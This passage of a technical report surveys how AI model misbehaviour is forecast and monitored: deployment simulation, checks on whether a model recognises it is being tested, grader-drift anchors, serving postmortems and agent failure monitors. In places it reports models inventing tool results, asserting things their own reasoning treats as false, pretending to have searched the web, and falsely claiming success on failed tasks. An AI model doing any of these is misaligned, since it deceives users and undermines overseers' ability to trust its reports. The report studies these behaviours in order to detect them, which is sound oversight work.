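Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, eleven for harmful content and nine for behaviour such as inventing tool results. The data come from ordinary ChatGPT use and exclude business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so they contain little of the work an invoice agent does. The simulation also stops after one reply, so users can't react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

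For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and hypotheses in advance. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The simulation also correctly predicted whether the rate of harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

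The main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, but the results did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows rates for four of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

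| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple, but its errors on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed this success. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

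They point out that the simulation did better in the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the old rate in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. Part of this advantage comes from how the categories were selected, because the old rate assumes no change and is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed. A team also doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

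The simulation beat the forecasts based on OpenAI's existing test (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected errors in the inputs to both comparisons after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded only in hindsight, with calculator hacking, which it would have found in the simulated replies before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. It found nothing new in 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. If the search always detects a kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, there is unlikely to be a new kind that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations.

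### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can miss because the new model's users write different things from the old model's users, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release. Write r(5.4) for the observed rate of a behaviour in GPT-5.4, and r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast. The second simulation gives r(5.4 → 5.4), the rate when GPT-5.4 replies again to its own users' conversations. The ratio of forecast to observation is then

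r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed inputs, because the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. The second bracket measures simulation error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same, but one rate comes from the simulation and the other from real use. The two can cancel. If changed inputs double the forecast and simulation error halves it, the forecast looks accurate although both parts are wrong.

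Simulation error was the main source of the largest misses, which surprised the researchers. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so simulation error must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software, because they generated the simulated replies with a different system from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because a web search today doesn't return what it returned last month. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so an unrealistic tool is a plausible cause of that miss. However, the decomposition doesn't separate the effects of different parts of the simulation.

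It also can't show why the inputs changed. GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the first bracket combines outside changes with the model's influence on users.

Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. If they don't, replaying only the most recent conversations would be better than drawing on a longer period, as the study did.

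A team can run the second simulation only once the new model is in use. Before release, it can measure simulation error with the old model, by having that model reply again to its own users' conversations and comparing the result with its known rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.2 from such a check on GPT-5.5. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to the same conversations. The ratio between the two models is still right if the simulation halves every rate, but not if it distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's, as it might if one of them uses tools more often.

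OpenAI forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health, with no other significant changes. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A team that improves its simulator should keep the old version working until it has checked that version's forecasts.

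### Simulating an agent's tools

Tools matter much more for an agent than for a chat model, since one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased agent use live tools could cause the very damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and let GPT-5.5 redo the last turn while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tool responses. This simulator had four aids:

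- the original run, so that it could repeat the recorded response when the new agent made the same call, including any outage
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where commands could run
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the real and simulated versions of the same turn and asked which was real, a variant of the classifier test. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

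This is a large improvement, but the same model simulated the tools and judged the result, so it may miss flaws that it produces. For a forecast, a match between simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is better evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in the simulation, its rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI still uses such simulations, and its assessment of GPT-6 Astra included one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

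An invoice team could likewise give its simulator the original lookups and their responses, a copy of the accounting database from the day of the original run, and read-only access to the live system. The original run helps less if the new agent soon takes a different path. For example, if the new agent asks for a supplier's whole payment history and the original agent never did, the simulator will have no recorded response to copy.

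### Whether the model recognises a test

A forecast is also misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways: they asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about an alignment test, and searched it for any thoughts about oversight.

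| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests covered both alignment and abilities such as programming and mathematics. The model recognised them mostly by their format, for instance an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these cues because real users wrote them.

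Oddly, both kinds of reasoning were rarer in the simulation than in real use. A reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and that the simulation without simulated tools had fewer of them. If so, an agent's tools could lead it to realise that it is in a trial. In a trial with Polish invoices, the invoices would be real, but an agent that schedules a payment and never finds it in the accounting system might notice that its decisions have no effect. The team could simulate the payment confirmation as well. Low rates of suspicious reasoning are reassuring, though a model might recognise a test without writing this down.

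### Older conversations and rare failures

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error factor for the misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

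Old chats predict agentic behaviours much less accurately than other behaviours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours related to agentic work, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, so little in them resembles a long task.

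Even with recent data, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, but this can't help if a new ability creates a risk that no old conversation would bring out.

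### A changed grader

Every rate above depends on a grader, and graders change too. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's results on the older test because OpenAI had changed its graders after publishing the originals. If a grader changes unnoticed between the forecast and the check, the decomposition will count any resulting difference as simulation error.

Li separates a changed grader from a changed system with anchors, which are old items that people have labelled and that never change. For the invoice agent, these could be 200 past runs with reviewers' verdicts. After every fifth new run, the grader also scores a randomly chosen anchor. If y is the grader's score and h the human one, both between 0 and 1, the monitor records

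g = (y − h + 1) / 2

and compares it with the average that the original grader achieved on the same anchors. A decline in the agent can't affect g, because the agent doesn't produce the anchors. A lasting shift in g therefore means that the grader has changed.

One e-process monitors the anchors for a shift in either direction, and others monitor the new runs for a decline in quality. A rule then combines them:

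- If neither raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the new runs do, or at most W items later, the grader has changed.
- If only the new runs raise an alarm, or the anchors follow more than W items later, the system has changed.

The waiting period W is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new runs, which may trigger an alarm before the anchors do. The change therefore has to show up in the anchor scores soon enough. Li simulated a much stricter grader with 200 anchors, scoring one after every fifth item, and the rule correctly attributed the drop to the grader in all 60 trials. With 50 anchors and one scored after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 trials.

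Li also tested two real changes, using ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. The first replaced one version of Google's Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors, the monitor detected this change in all 60 trials on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, it detected the change in only four of 60 trials on each. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because higher scores can't trigger an alarm about declining quality.

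The second change, an instruction to grade more strictly, is a better test. The table shows how often the rule wrongly blamed the system.

| Waiting period W | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 trials | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The summaries did better because the new instruction lowered their scores further, so the change showed up in the anchors sooner. Waiting longer doesn't cause more false verdicts against the grader, but it delays the verdict when the system is at fault. At 500 invoices a week, 300 items take about four days.

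In half of these trials the system had also declined, and the rule counts "grader" as the right answer because nobody can trust the scores until the grader is fixed. This is sensible, but a team that receives this verdict still has to check the agent after fixing the grader. When only the system had declined, the monitor for assistant answers identified the decline in 41 of 60 trials, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the grader in two.

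Anchors also become outdated. If the finance department lowers its signature limit and the team updates the grader's instructions, the grader's correct verdicts will no longer match the old labels. The monitor will then report that the grader has changed, and the labels will need revising. Anchors drawn from all kinds of invoice are also poor at detecting a change that affects only the grading of handwritten ones.

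### Small faults in serving the model

The agent can change too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that run its Claude models degraded their answers in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.
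- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed an old compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden it. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could even depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

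About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Other users noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault is even harder to detect in a noisy evaluation when it affects only a small share of runs. Suppose a fault raises the invoice agent's failure rate from 1% to 10% on the runs it affects. If it affects 0.8% of runs, the overall rate rises only to 1.07%, and a test at the 5% level needs about 120,000 runs to detect the rise with 80% power. If it affects 16% of runs, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, and about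 500 runs are enough.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where tests take the same route as real requests.

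### Changes around an unchanged model

In spring 2026 users again complained, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Why tests did not reveal the harm |
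|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | They showed only slightly weaker results, and much shorter waits |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write short answers | 16 to 20 April | The set of evaluations was too narrow |

The bug came from an attempt to save computation. When a user returned after an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it deleted it at every later turn. The agent kept working but lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

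The instruction to write short answers came out together with a new model, Opus 4.7, so a before-and-after comparison could not have separated their effects. Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on both the new model and its predecessor. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, so the new model was not the cause.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Monitoring the order of an agent's actions can reveal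 a change that a provider's own evaluations miss. InfoQ also quotes a user's warning that such declines are easy to notice in conversation, but that an automated process may run three more tasks before anyone notices.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the agent's instructions, and to release changes gradually if they could reduce quality.

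### An order for diagnosis

These cases suggest an order for investigating a mismatch. The first checks should be those that take the least effort and those that later checks depend on.

1. **List every recent change**, with its date and the share of runs it affects. Include the model, its instructions and settings, the software around it, the tools, the grader and the simulator. Routine changes belong on the list too.
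2. **Check the grader** by having it score the anchors again. If it has changed, grade the old and new runs with the same version before comparing them.
3. **Divide the failures into groups**, for instance by server, software version, type of invoice and length of any pause. A fault that barely moves the overall rate may be obvious in one group.
4. **Check the agent** by giving it recorded situations from the assessment, through the same route as real requests, and comparing its next action with the recorded one. Repeat each situation several times, because the agent's choices vary by chance. Recorded tool responses stop being valid once the agent does something different, so the comparison should end there.
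5. **Check the inputs** by running the current agent in the simulator on both old and new invoices.
6. **Check the tools and people** by comparing the simulator with real use on the same new invoices.
7. **Reverse the suspected change** on its own, and see whether the failure rate returns to normal.

Suppose the invoice agent failed on 1% of invoices in June, both in the simulator and in real use, and on 3% in October. Each row of the table changes one thing.

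| Agent | Invoices | Tools and people | Grader | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | June | simulated | June | 1.0% |
| October | June | simulated | June | 1.1% |
| October | October | simulated | June | 1.3% |
| October | October | real | June | 2.9% |
| October | October | real | October | 3.0% |

With 2,000 runs in each row, the small differences could be chance, but the jump from 1.3% to 2.9% almost certainly isn't. It suggests the cause is the tools or the people. The simulator matched real use in June, so the tools or the people have probably changed since then.

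The table can still mislead when two causes interact. A simulator that never pauses would not trigger a bug like the one in Claude Code, which appears only after an idle hour, so the failures would show up in the row for real tools even though the fault is in the agent. Step 3 guards against this because the failures would be concentrated in runs with a long pause. The table also requires access to the June agent and grader, which a provider may not allow. Saved runs and human-labelled anchors can partly replace them if the team collected them before the change.

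The last step needs its own check. InfoQ reports that one user still found Claude Code's instruction to write short answers after Anthropic had announced its removal.

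## Checks written by the agent compared with outside monitors

Diagnosis can begin only after somebody notices a problem. Users noticed the faults in Claude Code, but an agent that works unattended needs an automatic alarm. The agent could create one by writing checks into its own software. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well such checks detect failures after the environment changes.

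One paper studied agents that write a program, which then does the job without calling a language model. A team that processes invoices might prefer this because a program is faster and easier to inspect than a model that reads every invoice. The agent runs the program, studies its failures and revises the code over several rounds, keeping a new version only if it does the task better. This process doesn't test whether the program's checks would detect a failure after release.

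### Measuring failure and detection

The programs played the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo and the survival game Craftax, autoscaled a simulated online service by adding and removing servers, and compiled a daily report from AppWorld's simulated apps. The main results come from programs written by OpenAI's Codex using GPT-6.1 Sol. Parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment. In one change, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three. In another, a payment app swapped sender and receiver in its lists. Separate AI sessions that had no access to the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers kept only those that left the task possible.

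Each program ran for ten episodes (games or days) under each change. If J⁰ is its average score in the original environment and J⁻ its average score in the changed one, the program failed if

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

Replacing ½ with 0.3 or 0.7 made little difference to the results. A detector missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. The study compared four detectors:

- The program's own checks test assumptions that the author wrote down, such as what an action costs. Each check can be confirmed, contradicted or neither at every step. In most domains, it raises an alarm after at least three contradictions, provided they outnumber the confirmations.
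- The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes in an episode is less than half the average from 20 normal runs.
- The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears. It raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range, or when successes fall below a learned minimum.
- The monitor on request is one that the author, or a fresh session of the same model, writes when asked after finishing the program.

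### Missed failures and needless alarms

The table covers Codex programs that contained checks. Its last column shows how often the general monitor raised an alarm when the environment had changed but the program still worked.

| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | General monitor's needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
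| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The outcome rule was the best choice in the first three domains. It missed few failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of the changed cases in which the program still worked. Programs in AppWorld can't use it because they can't observe whether their reports are correct. The invoice agent has a similar problem, because its log doesn't contain the correct decisions.

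The general monitor detects shifts whether or not they are harmful. Only 36% of the changed Seaquest cases it flagged were failures, compared with 82% for the outcome rule. In Craftax it was useless because it raised an alarm on 68% of days without any change. The monitor on request was a good compromise in Seaquest, where it missed 25% of failures across all 40 programs and raised an alarm in 8% of cases where the program still worked.

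Making the programs' own checks more sensitive doesn't solve the problem. If a single contradiction triggered an alarm in Seaquest, the checks would miss only 11% of failures but would also raise an alarm in 79% of unchanged games.

The miss rates are uncertain because the study had few programs and changes. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the full Seaquest set. When Cao and colleagues pooled all programs written under the standard instructions, the lower bounds of the 95% intervals for the miss rate were 40% in Seaquest, 44% in autoscaling, 8% in Kangaroo and 73% in AppWorld. Only the AppWorld result is firm evidence that the checks miss more than half of failures. The researchers chose the AppWorld failure criterion after two earlier ones had produced too few failures, which would normally weaken the result. But they then preregistered this criterion and repeated the study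 with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures.

### Repairing the missed failures

A missed failure matters most if the agent could have repaired it. Cao and colleagues therefore called back the agent that wrote the program after every failure, without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all such failures in autoscaling (37) and AppWorld (55). Some of these programs contained no checks. The Seaquest programs kept 5% of their original performance after the change and regained 81% after the repair.

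The monitor's report didn't improve Codex's repairs, so Codex needed only a signal to investigate. Weaker models needed more help, and in autoscaling, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B seldom managed a repair even when the monitor called them.

### A check whose condition never arises

In Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. After one change to the game, divers swam away as the submarine approached. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten games because the number of divers on board had stopped changing at its usual rate.

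The check was correct but covered too few of the relations in the records. An invoice program could fail in the same way. Suppose it checks that every payment it schedules appears in the accounting system. If an update then stops it from finding any matching orders, it sends every invoice to a person and schedules no payments, so the check never runs.

Cao and colleagues tested whether coverage was the cause by adding relations to the programs' checks without changing the programs themselves. A relation here is one statistic of one recorded variable. A relation was informative if it had raised alarms for other programs under the same change, so choosing informative relations required knowing the change. The table shows the share of failures missed.

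| Checks | Seaquest | Autoscaling, seven models | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own checks only | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| With informative relations | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| With as many unrelated relations | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| With 32 random relations | 4% | 4% | 15% |

The results with random relations show that a team doesn't have to guess the change in advance, but it does need enough relations. With eight random relations, 25% of the Seaquest failures still went undetected. All the added relations came from the general monitor's list of statistics, which the researchers had developed on Seaquest. The experiment therefore shows that the records contained the evidence, but not that an agent would choose these statistics itself.

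Unlike the programs' own checks, the general monitor also had 20 normal runs for reference. When the researchers used the same runs to learn how often each check was normally contradicted, the checks still missed 61% of Seaquest failures. When they also learned how often each check was normally confirmed, the miss rate fell to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of unchanged games. In the diver example, confirmations fall to zero. A team can apply this idea with little effort by counting how often each of its checks runs and investigating any that stop.

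### Telling the author what the checks are for

In the standard Seaquest experiment, the agent was asked to write checks but not told that its program would later run alone. A further experiment added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the game might change and that only a failed check could call the agent back. With this paragraph, the miss rate of new Codex programs fell from 69% to 6%, while false alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged games. All 16 new programs checked that rescues continued within a time limit, which none of the standard programs did. Without these progress checks, their miss rate would have been 70%.

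In AppWorld, a similar paragraph reduced Codex's miss rate from 95% to 0%, with no alarms on unchanged days. These programs couldn't observe success, so they compared different ways of getting the same information, such as checking that a filtered request returned the same items as filtering the full list. The programs were about three times as long as the standard ones, and their reports were correct on 96% of normal days instead of 100%. Cao and colleagues had predicted that the informed checks would still miss at least half of failures in AppWorld and at least 30% in Seaquest.

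Three open models gained little or nothing from the paragraph in AppWorld. The miss rate fell from 94% to 84% for Qwen 3.8 27B but rose from 86% to 100% for Gemma and from 51% to 87% for Mistral. Mistral's 51% is misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day whether or not anything had changed.

Asking Codex for broad coverage worked less well than explaining the monitor's purpose. When asked for a Seaquest monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, Codex wrote one that missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games. Telling Codex to test the ranges on separate normal games barely helped, because the few games it tried didn't cover the normal variation.

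### Better detection or better repair

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much a missed alarm reduces task success over time. They combined recorded results into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. The agent could be called back at most once, and its repaired program took over the next day. For programs whose checks failed after the change, the table shows total task success relative to that of the original program in an unchanged environment.

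| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Monitor on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing the programs' own checks with the general monitor added 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in autoscaling. Keeping the checks and replacing Codex with a perfect repairer added only 0.01 and 0.03, because even a perfect repairer can't help if it isn't called in time. In 61 Seaquest deployments, the checks never called the agent in 22 and called it before the change in another 24, which used up the only repair session. If early calls had not used up that session, the general monitor's advantage in Seaquest would have been 0.21.

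The result depends on a capable repairer. For Mistral and Gemma in autoscaling, the general monitor raised the value only from 0.38 to about 0.47, and a perfect repairer would have added about another 0.4. The comparison also leaves out the cost of each call, which the next section discusses.

### Whether agents notice changes while they work

Cao and colleagues' programs ran without a model monitoring them. An agent that calls a model at every step receives the evidence as it arrives, but other tests from 2026 suggest that it often fails to draw the right conclusion.

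In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents made a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule, which they could explore by testing cases of their own. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another without telling the agents. They asked the agents to describe the rule once before the change and once after. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 63.7% for identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6%. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, agents gave the same description both times. Forcing agents to test more cases didn't improve their decisions, possibly because the cases they chose were uninformative.

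An agent can notice a change and still keep to its old plan. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks for agents and changed one condition that a successful solution had relied on, such as whether a folder was writable. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the loss. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok in only 47.1%. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled the runs for recognition and revision, and it might follow GPT-5.5's own reasoning more easily.

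As with Codex, clear instructions can help a capable model. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of equivalent tools and silently changed which group worked. Telling the agents to reuse the last successful tool and to switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score for using the working group from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models improved by at most 0.07. The score of 0.14 understates GPT-5.5's ability, because the model had often called the working tools alongside the others and so completed most tasks.

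Silent API failures are harder to detect because a wrong result can look normal. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), twelve models used commercial APIs that returned no results, instead of an error, when a request contained an unfamiliar term. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no matching records existed. Declaring the permitted terms in the API's machine-readable description eliminated the failure. All four authors are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the APIs, but the remedy doesn't depend on that service.

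### Acting on the evidence

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests a check in which the software around the agent sends extra requests. For the accounting system that ignores the "unpaid" filter, the software could request one supplier's unpaid invoices, its other invoices and the full list. The first two counts should add up to the third. If the system returns the same 40 invoices each time, the check fails because 40 + 40 is not 40. However, a correct warning may not change an agent's answer.

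Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with such faults. Warning the agent that the check had failed reduced this only to 70.1%. Also letting it answer that the number couldn't be determined reduced it to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. When the software withheld the suspect number, 1.7% of answers were wrong. Most of this gain came from the models declining to answer, so an invoice agent would still need a person to finish those cases.

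An agent's final report is also an unreliable way to detect failure. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success on 64 of those 71. The paper's outside monitor, which combines signals such as the length of the agent's output and unexpected changes on the screen, detected 42.3% of failures with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. It typically detected them 31 steps before the run ended, early enough for someone to intervene.

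Such monitors get much of their accuracy from the fact that failing runs are long. In Kumar and colleagues' study, ranking finished runs by the total amount of text the agent produced worked almost as well as using the full monitor. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, therefore recommend reporting how much a monitor improves on transcript length alone. They found that, at realistic failure rates, only 6% to 25% of flagged runs had failed. They recommend using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

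Exact checks avoid many of these false alarms where the task allows them. Dubey compared a statistical monitor with recalculating an agent's total from its tool results. Recalculation alone detected 60% of failures, and adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor detected 54% with a false alarm rate of 17%. Recalculation can't detect a plausible wrong number from the tool itself, so comparing independent requests is still useful.

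### Interpreting novelty alerts with the agent's reasoning

The general monitor raises needless alarms, so its users need a way to tell which of the changes it detects are harmful. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose two layers of monitoring. In the first, a separate detector for each data stream flags inputs unlike those the agent learned from. Each alert activates the second layer, which gives a human operator information about how the agent is handling the input, such as its written reasoning. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a cautious fallback.

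One example is an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The first layer, a novelty detector, flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The agent's reasoning shows that it has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and taken a cautious action, so the operator lets it continue. The operator could not have decided this from the alert alone, because the detector would have raised the same alert if the agent had misread the signal.

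This case is hypothetical. Flehmig and colleagues derived their framework from a literature review, ran no experiment, and acknowledge that the framework lacks extensive empirical validation. They assume that software and APIs work reliably, which excludes the silent failures above, and that the operator has time to decide.

Kumar and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for the second layer. Phrases such as "going in circles" appeared in the reasoning of 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. The reasoning can therefore contain signs of trouble that the final report omits. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so it can also be misleading.

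Execution records could serve the same purpose when a program has no written reasoning. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled records of its own Seaquest programs and asked whether each program was failing. Codex reported a failure in 94% of episodes with a real failure and in 9% of those with a harmless change. Accuracy depends on the model and the setting. Another model, GLM-5.2, was given daily summaries of the autoscaling service and reported a change too early in 57% of deployments.

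The second layer can't help if the first raises no alert. The general monitor missed 61% of the AppWorld failures because it didn't record the formats and identities that had changed, so an operator who waited for its alerts would not have examined those cases. A team that uses two layers should therefore also send the operator a random sample of the runs that triggered no alert.

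## When a discrepancy justifies revision

A team that finds a difference between its environment model and deployment can't use statistical significance alone to decide whether to revise the model, because with enough data every model fails some check. Suppose the invoice agent's failure rate rises from 1.00% to 1.05% at two companies. The change matters equally little per invoice at both, but the company that reviews 50,000 invoices a week has an 80% chance of detecting it within five weeks, while the one that reviews 500 a week would need more than nine years for the same chance.

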